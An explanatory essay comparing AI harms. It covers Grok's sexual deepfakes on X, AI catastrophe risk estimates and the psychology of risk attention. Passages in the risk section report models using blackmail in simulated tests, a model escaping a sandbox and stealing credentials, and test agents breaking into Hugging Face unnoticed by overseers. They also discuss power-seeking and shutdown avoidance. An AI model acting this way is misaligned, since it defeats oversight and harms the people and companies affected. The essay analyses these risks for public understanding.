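A sexual deepfake has a victim as soon as somebody makes it, and the case against it doesn't depend on how viewers later behave. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" after finding a sexualised image of herself that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted on X in January 2026 (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Victims may also have to deal with harassment, or with colleagues and classmates who have seen the image. There is much less evidence on how long the distress lasts or how it compares with distress over a real photograph.

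Prevalence is easier to measure. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a paper published in 2024, and 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. Such a survey can miss people who never find out that a deepfake of them exists, and it can count people who wrongly suspect that one does.

Grok then made such images much easier to produce. Users could reply to a woman's photo on X and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and it would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

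Two groups estimated how many of these images were sexual:

- The New York Times analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model picked out images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It used AI to help classify them and judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Scaling up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period gave about three million.

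The estimates differ partly because the Center also counted men and children and covered two more days. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which it scaled up to more than 23,000. With so few of these images in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center classified every image correctly.

Neither estimate is a count of sexual deepfakes. The Center's definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear, and it did not examine the original photos or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so some users may have edited pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist. But a smaller study suggests that consent was often missing. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected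 roughly 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or children. The two samples measured different things, so that share shouldn't be multiplied by three million, but it makes hundreds of thousands of deepfakes a cautious guess.

The number of victims is unknown because one person can appear in many images. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 videos per person. Many of the Grok images were milder than those videos, but Grok posted them where the victims' friends and followers could easily see them.

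X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A day later, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, says that the problem of nonconsensual AI images on X extends well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's attempts to study them.

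### Comparing the three

Sex robots are the most conspicuous of the three technologies, but the evidence that they harm anyone is the weakest. Sexual deepfakes have the clearest victims. AI companions are the hardest to rank because their average effects look small, but the worst alleged effects are deaths.

| Harm | Scale | Directness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex robots: aggression or contempt towards women | Few robot owners, though many more people have used dolls | Indirect, through the owner's attitudes and behaviour | Weak: surveys of doll owners can't show cause, and robot owners remain unstudied |
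| AI companions: loneliness and dependence | Most American teenagers have used one | Direct for the user, indirect for friends and family | Moderate that short-term effects on adults are small on average, weak for teenagers and heavy users |
| AI companions: suicide and violence | A few known cases, with the true number unknown | Direct if the chatbot encouraged the act | Strong that the deaths occurred, disputed that chatbots caused them |
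| Sexual deepfakes: abuse of the person shown | About 2 per cent of people in a ten-country survey, before Grok's millions of sexualised images | Direct | Strong that many people are victims, weaker on their exact number and on lasting effects |

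## How likely and how large are the harms expected from transformative AI?

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI rest on arguments about how a disaster could unfold and on the judgement of people who have studied those arguments, because no such disaster has happened yet. For the more conspicuous harms, researchers can survey doll owners and count the images Grok posted.

The possible disasters differ greatly in size. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the death of all 8.3 billion people, down to "the last human drawing the last breath". A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people, would leave more than seven billion survivors. A permanent loss of control over AI might kill nobody at first but still leave people unable to decide their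 own future.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The best-known route starts with AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, which researchers call misaligned systems. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets them out roughly as follows:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
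2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

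The argument depends on the premise that some systems will seek enough power to disempower everyone. Misalignment alone isn't enough to support the argument. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but people would have no reason to fear it.

Someone who wants to kill a great many people could ask an AI system, even one with no aims of its own, how to make and release a dangerous virus, which could then spread faster than governments can respond. This danger depends on lack of expertise being what stops such people now, and on AI being able to supply it. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Better advice might have corrected its mistakes. But Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told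 Scripps News that the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right or "the whole thing collapses".

Even a successful attack would probably leave survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation would not by itself cause extinction, because something would still have to kill the survivors. A virus can't search for people on remote islands, but a hostile AI system that kept running might. Misuse is therefore more likely to cause mass death than extinction.

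A small group could also use AI to seize power and keep it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the rulers, nobody would be left to refuse. This would require AI to replace almost all of the human cooperation that power depends on before opponents have AI good enough to resist. The AI would also have to do what its owners want, so progress on alignment could make a dictatorship easier. People might also lose their influence gradually, without anyone seizing power.

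AI researchers worry about some of these routes more than others. In the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, about 70 per cent thought that dangerous groups gaining powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a similar share said the same of authoritarian control over populations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A smaller share, 46 per cent, said so of the best-known route, powerful AI with the wrong goals. These figures measure how concerned researchers are, not how likely they think each harm is.

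### Would AI systems seek that much power?

The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system designed to cure cancer and one designed to build bridges would both do better with more money and computers. Thorstad doesn't dispute that, but he denies that such systems would therefore try to take over. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for a takeover works only if AI systems would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get what they want.

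Trained systems can learn the wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these are very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every human a tumour to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

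Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing in 2021. They defined an agent's power in a situation *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals.

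Turner and colleagues then showed that having more options tends to give an agent more power. In a simplified case, shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three. If four different values are randomly assigned, one to each outcome, the best outcome will be among the three in 75 per cent of cases, so staying on is better for most possible goals. They conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

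Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world in the model, so the same mathematics implies that most agents would go there, which would make the danger easy to fix. If a clever agent would recognise the trick and stay out, then the number of options is a poor guide to its behaviour.

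Thorstad's last objection is that training does not pick goals at random. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more possible sets of values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to have become a criminal.

Thorstad's critique seriously weakens the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to take over. It weakens Carlsmith's argument less, because that argument requires only that *some* systems seek power on a large enough scale. The conversation with GPT-4o is also weak evidence, because a system can give the right moral answer and then behave differently. Models have resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's simulated tests. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that another model, trained where it could exploit flaws in its reward system, broke out of a simulated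 sandbox and stole credentials to complete its task. Neither case comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity, but both suggest that a model may not obey a rule it understands.

A gap in the argument for the danger doesn't show that the danger is unlikely. Thorstad mainly claims that the leading arguments don't establish the danger, and that policies on this scale ought to have stronger support. That is a good reason to doubt estimates near 100 per cent, but it isn't enough to determine whether the right figure is 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

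### Physical limits and checkpoints

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema magazine, that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, even if it became better than people at almost any mental task. They wrote the essay after leading AI experts signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

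They argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. AI does none of these to people today. It depends on people for electricity, chips and networks, and a superintelligent system would presumably take this into account and try to keep them alive. It could manage without people only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran automatically. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so that would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. Governments could also refuse to let AI control weapons of mass destruction.

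Richards and colleagues concede that misuse of less advanced AI could cause massive death, and that extinction by superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility". They also want some research on the risk to continue.

The best reply is that dependence protects people only while it lasts. A system that needed human workers for 20 years could cooperate for that long, and people might take its good behaviour as proof that they could safely automate more. The checkpoints work only if people recognise the danger and agree to stop, even when the next step is profitable and a competitor may take it anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says AI companies already face this pressure to continue. Dependence is also a much weaker argument against loss of control than against extinction, because a system that needed human labour would have a reason to control the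 people who supply it.

An AI might get around some physical limits by manipulating people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a much smarter system tricking someone into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Richards and colleagues propose teaching people to spot manipulation and building tools against it, as companies do with phishing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that doomsday predictions can't be proved or disproved. That is largely true of the scenario as a whole, but researchers can test parts of it, such as how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory.

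The Noema essay is most convincing as an argument against sudden extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it could run power stations would soon lose its own electricity. The argument is much less reassuring if companies have already automated the power stations.

### What surveys and forecasters say

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which took place in December 2024 but came out only in September 2026. The group emailed nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent replied. Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", they gave a median answer of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because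 a minority gave very high answers. A quarter put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted. If other sceptics also refused, the average would be too high.

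In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. These figures are now dated, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. These errors weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower extinction figure over the experts', though they don't show that it is wrong.

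In late spring 2026 the institute asked experts, forecasters and the public about a different outcome, an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes the institute's polls as the best evidence available and concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high.

Some AI researchers have published personal estimates of the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table shows how much the questions behind these estimates differ.

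| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
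| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | More than 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Williams | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

### Why the estimates range so widely

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk from below 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. The estimates differ partly because some people mean extinction and others include disempowerment. An estimate may also assume that governments will step in, or, like Williams's, that they won't.

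Even people who agree on the definition can reach very different estimates, because their disagreements about each claim multiply. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six claims a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a total of 53 per cent (0.9⁶), while someone who gives each claim 30 per cent gets 0.07 per cent. Carlsmith's own figures came to about 5 per cent in 2021, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. There is no record of similar events to show which estimate is closer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

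Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely any future AI advance was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and asked others only about cases caused by human inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but its median estimate was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader one. Respondents could also disagree about whether "the human species" would have lost its power if a few people used AI to rule everyone else forever.

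Who is asked matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, before the event began. By contrast, when a survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most, only 3 per cent named the threat to human existence, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* That doesn't contradict AI Impacts' finding that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent risk, because someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about a harm they consider almost certain.

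*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer of 241 models to the AI Impacts question was also 10 per cent. The models' answers varied far less than those of human experts, but they probably reflect published surveys, so they don't settle the question.

### What 2026 added

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Insider.gr reports that the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in while it was happening, and that hundreds of agents worked together to reach the open internet. Other AI developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

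The break-in shows that agents can attack a real company in pursuit of a narrow task, and that their overseers can fail to notice. This is a problem for anyone who relies on checkpoints. But it doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power, could have resisted a determined attempt to stop them, or could have hurt anyone physically. Hubinger himself says the risk from current models remains low.

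AI has also become more capable. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long skilled people take to do the same work. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in the most recent data. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts produced with AI. These results make very capable AI by the 2030s more plausible, which supports Carlsmith's first claim. They also make it more plausible that AI could give attackers expert help, but they provide very little evidence about what very capable systems would try to do.

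According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The report, published in February, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

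Opinion may have shifted since then. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34 per cent of researchers preferred slower AI progress and an equal share preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them can't show how many researchers changed their minds. In September, most of the national security experts surveyed for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Their answers depend on how much risk they would tolerate as well as how large they think the risk is.

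### Is the danger still remote?

"Remote" can mean far off or unlikely. Forecasts of when AI might match people at all kinds of work now span most of a century, but the earliest dates are near.

| Forecast | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI "could kill us all", in the view of people building it | By the end of the decade | Coxon, September 2026 |
| AI comparable to a "technology of the century" | By 2040 | Median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2025 |
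| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 | AI Impacts, December 2024 |
| Machines can take over every occupation | Even chance by 2098 | AI Impacts, December 2024 |

The last two dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart, even though machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably take over every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. The earlier date has moved up from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the latest. The respondents answered before the events of 2026, so they may expect faster progress now.

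The best argument for slower forecasts is that AI has to change workplaces as well as pass tests. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, and the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the phrase "technology of the century" from the panel. Such a technology would bring enormous change, but arguably less than the industrial revolution did. By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that AI could soon help to build better AI, which would speed up everything else. He has better data than outsiders, but he also has a stake in the company's success.

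Very capable AI can therefore no longer safely be called "far off". Catastrophe may still be "unlikely", since a median estimate puts its chance at 10 per cent. Companies are spending heavily to build the technology that Andrew Ng thought too distant to worry about when he compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a reply that the situation is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe. They also point out that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself. If those methods needed 20 years of work and such AI arrived by 2042, the work would already be starting late.

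## Why do some harms hold attention more than larger ones?

Sex robots get a lot of attention, although nobody has shown that they harm anyone. An AI catastrophe would be far worse, yet the public ranks AI well below several other problems. Psychologists have studied such mismatches between attention and harm since the 1970s, and some of their best-known explanations have held up much better than others.

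### What comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) looked for its effects in people's beliefs about death. In one experiment, the researchers told 40 people in Oregon that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes.

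| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Participants in a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also tended to give higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones that killed about as many people. For example, they thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when the reverse was true. The local newspaper had a similar slant, reporting homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides. Warning other participants about these biases didn't improve their estimates.

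The experiment became a standard example of how the news distorts people's sense of risk, but only the claim about news coverage has held up. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated them compared with undramatic ones. Overall, the data were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates than if it did. The two later samples were small (45 and 85 people), though most other studies using the same causes of death also found no effect of drama. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among friends and acquaintances more closely than the deaths in the news.

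Pachur acknowledges that coverage may still affect how much people worry, or which problems they want governments to tackle. Someone who knows that hardly anybody owns a sex robot may still read every article about them.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first, while 15 experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

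When Slovic and his colleagues asked how many people each technology killed in an average year, the League members and the students both gave nuclear power the lowest figure, so they had not simply overestimated how many people it killed. They were considering other things, including how many people might die in a disastrous year.

To find out what else mattered, Slovic's team asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Most of the differences came down to two broad qualities:

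- dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary, unfair and able to kill many people at once;
- unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

People rated hazards that inspired more dread as riskier and wanted governments to regulate them more strictly. These results describe the average ratings of groups, and qualities such as dread are much worse at predicting how worried a particular person will be.

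Loss of control over AI would presumably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Sex robots are unfamiliar, but people choose to buy them and nobody expects them to cause mass death, so dread is a poor explanation for the attention they get. If dread explained attention, we would also expect more public concern about an AI catastrophe than there is.

### One victim and many

An AI catastrophe has no victim to picture yet, which might make it easier to ignore. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 for completing a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story.

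Identifying a victim probably has a much smaller effect than this. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

Public interest in AI seems to respond to individual tragedies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at internet searches after several prominent warnings about AI, including the 2023 statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, among them Adam Raine's. But parents also learned from these stories about a danger in a product their children might be using, so the searches can't show whether people were reacting to Adam Raine in particular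 or to the risk to their own families.

People also respond weakly to the number of victims. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in ponds of waste oil, and asked how much they would pay for nets to keep the birds out. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average the groups offered $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by only a tenth. Some of this insensitivity may come from the wording, because the survey also told participants what share of all the birds was at risk, and even 200,000 was only about 2 per cent.

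In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. To make another group think harder about scale, they first asked it the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. That group then set the threshold for human extinction at 9.5 per cent.

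The change made no clear difference to what people wanted to do. Both groups gave extinction about the same weight when sharing limited resources between it and healthcare, education, transport, homelessness or law and order. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected harm left people's priorities unchanged. People may set priorities without comparing probabilities and numbers of deaths, in which case better figures alone won't change those priorities.

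### Disgust and sexual technology

Sex robots might hold attention because some people find them disgusting. Psychologists once thought that even disgust at something unrelated made people's moral judgments harsher. In a 2011 experiment, 57 students drank something bitter, something sweet or water, and then judged actions such as shoplifting and sex between second cousins. The students who had the bitter drink condemned the actions more strongly.

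That finding has not replicated well. Eleven research teams repeated the experiment with 1,137 people, and their combined results, published in 2020, showed no clear effect. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined many experiments on unrelated disgust and found a small average effect, which nearly disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

People who are easily disgusted tend to condemn unusual sexual behaviour more, but this correlation can't show that disgust causes the condemnation. In 2020, Mika Koverola and colleagues ran two experiments, with 172 and 260 people, in which participants read about someone who visited a brothel staffed by humans or by robots. They condemned the customer less when the prostitute was a robot. We would expect the opposite if disgust at the machines were the main reason for moral objections. Disgust could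 still make people more tempted to read and share a story about sex robots without making them judge the owners more harshly.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

People may also give extinction less attention because they don't see it as very different from other disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested testing this by comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody would agree on the order, so the test is whether they see a larger gap between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first gap contains more deaths, but the second includes the loss of every future generation, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

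In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and extinction. The researchers counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was larger than the difference between the first and second. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent of Britons and 19 per cent of Americans thought so. Other participants saw altered versions of the question.

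| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| Killing people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Killing people, with a wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

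The zebra and sterility versions make the immediate deaths less prominent, and more people then noticed the permanent loss. The sterility result is less secure, since the difference among Americans could have been chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The effect of the reminder supports this, though the reminder may also have hinted at which answer the researchers expected.

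Telling participants that the future would be wonderful works differently, because it changes the facts as well as drawing attention to them. A person who thinks extinction is as bad as whatever it prevents should give a different answer after learning that the future would be free of war, crime and sadness. The usual answer may also be reasonable, since somebody who cares mainly about people who already exist has a good reason to consider the gap with more deaths the larger one. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans didn't find extinction uniquely bad.

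People who work to prevent extinction see it very differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited some through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and 24 of the 28 who answered the original question found extinction uniquely bad. If these views led them into the work, they may notice risks to the distant future that others miss, but their views are a poor guide to how much everyone else cares about those risks.

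### Catastrophe can be vivid too

Salience can also make an AI catastrophe seem more likely than it is. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have given millions of people a picture of machines taking over. A detailed story about how AI could kill everyone may seem more convincing than a bare statement that it could, even though each extra detail is one more thing that has to happen.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this problem with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and its average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Its average answer was 0.47 per cent, over three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than one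 of them alone. Someone who finds a takeover story persuasive therefore has reason to check whether they would give the same probability to its individual steps.

Films could also have the opposite effect. Trippenbach and colleagues think films make people dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction. They want to mobilise the public against AI risks and recommend talking about jobs and children instead, partly because messages about extinction did worst in their tests. But they don't measure how films affect people's beliefs. A familiar plot may well frighten some viewers and make others laugh at the idea.

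### How people rank AI harms now

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that when polls ask directly about losing control of AI, typically around 60 per cent of people are concerned.

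These results are compatible, because someone can be concerned about a problem and still consider five others more urgent. Coleman and colleagues found the same pattern for extinction from any cause. In 2022, 63 per cent of their American participants agreed that reducing the risk "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In 2024 they asked other Americans to rank eight issues by how important it was for society to prioritise them. On average, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People also disagreed more about extinction than about any other issue, with many ranking it near the top and many near the bottom.

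A survey in which people can only agree or disagree can make almost any harm look like a top priority. Rankings are better evidence of priorities, but they depend on what else is on the list, and Coleman's list had no other AI harm. In experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons, people worried more about present AI harms such as bias than about a future catastrophe, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

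In April 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of how concerned 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts were about several possible effects of AI. The table gives the share of each group who said they were "extremely" or "very" concerned.

| Possible effect of AI | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
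| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |

Experts and the public agreed about bias and inaccurate information. They differed most about jobs and relationships. Experts may know more about AI, but they have no special knowledge of what it is like to lose a job or a friend, and many experts benefit from AI's success. The gap is less clear on catastrophe, because the researchers AI Impacts surveyed also worried less about misaligned AI than about misuse.

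### An earlier case: "Unfinished Business"

In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar difference between experts and the public. About 75 of its managers and experts spent nearly a year comparing 31 environmental problems for the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987). They ranked the problems separately on four kinds of risk: cancer, other damage to health, damage to nature, and damage to welfare, such as harm to buildings. They did not try to combine the four rankings.

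Frederick Allen, who took part, compared the results with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). These were some of the largest differences:

| Problem | Public's ranking, out of 15 | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1st | Medium to low |
| Accidents at chemical plants | 3rd | Medium to low |
| Indoor air pollution | 10th | High for health |
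| Global warming | 15th | High for nature and welfare, low for health |

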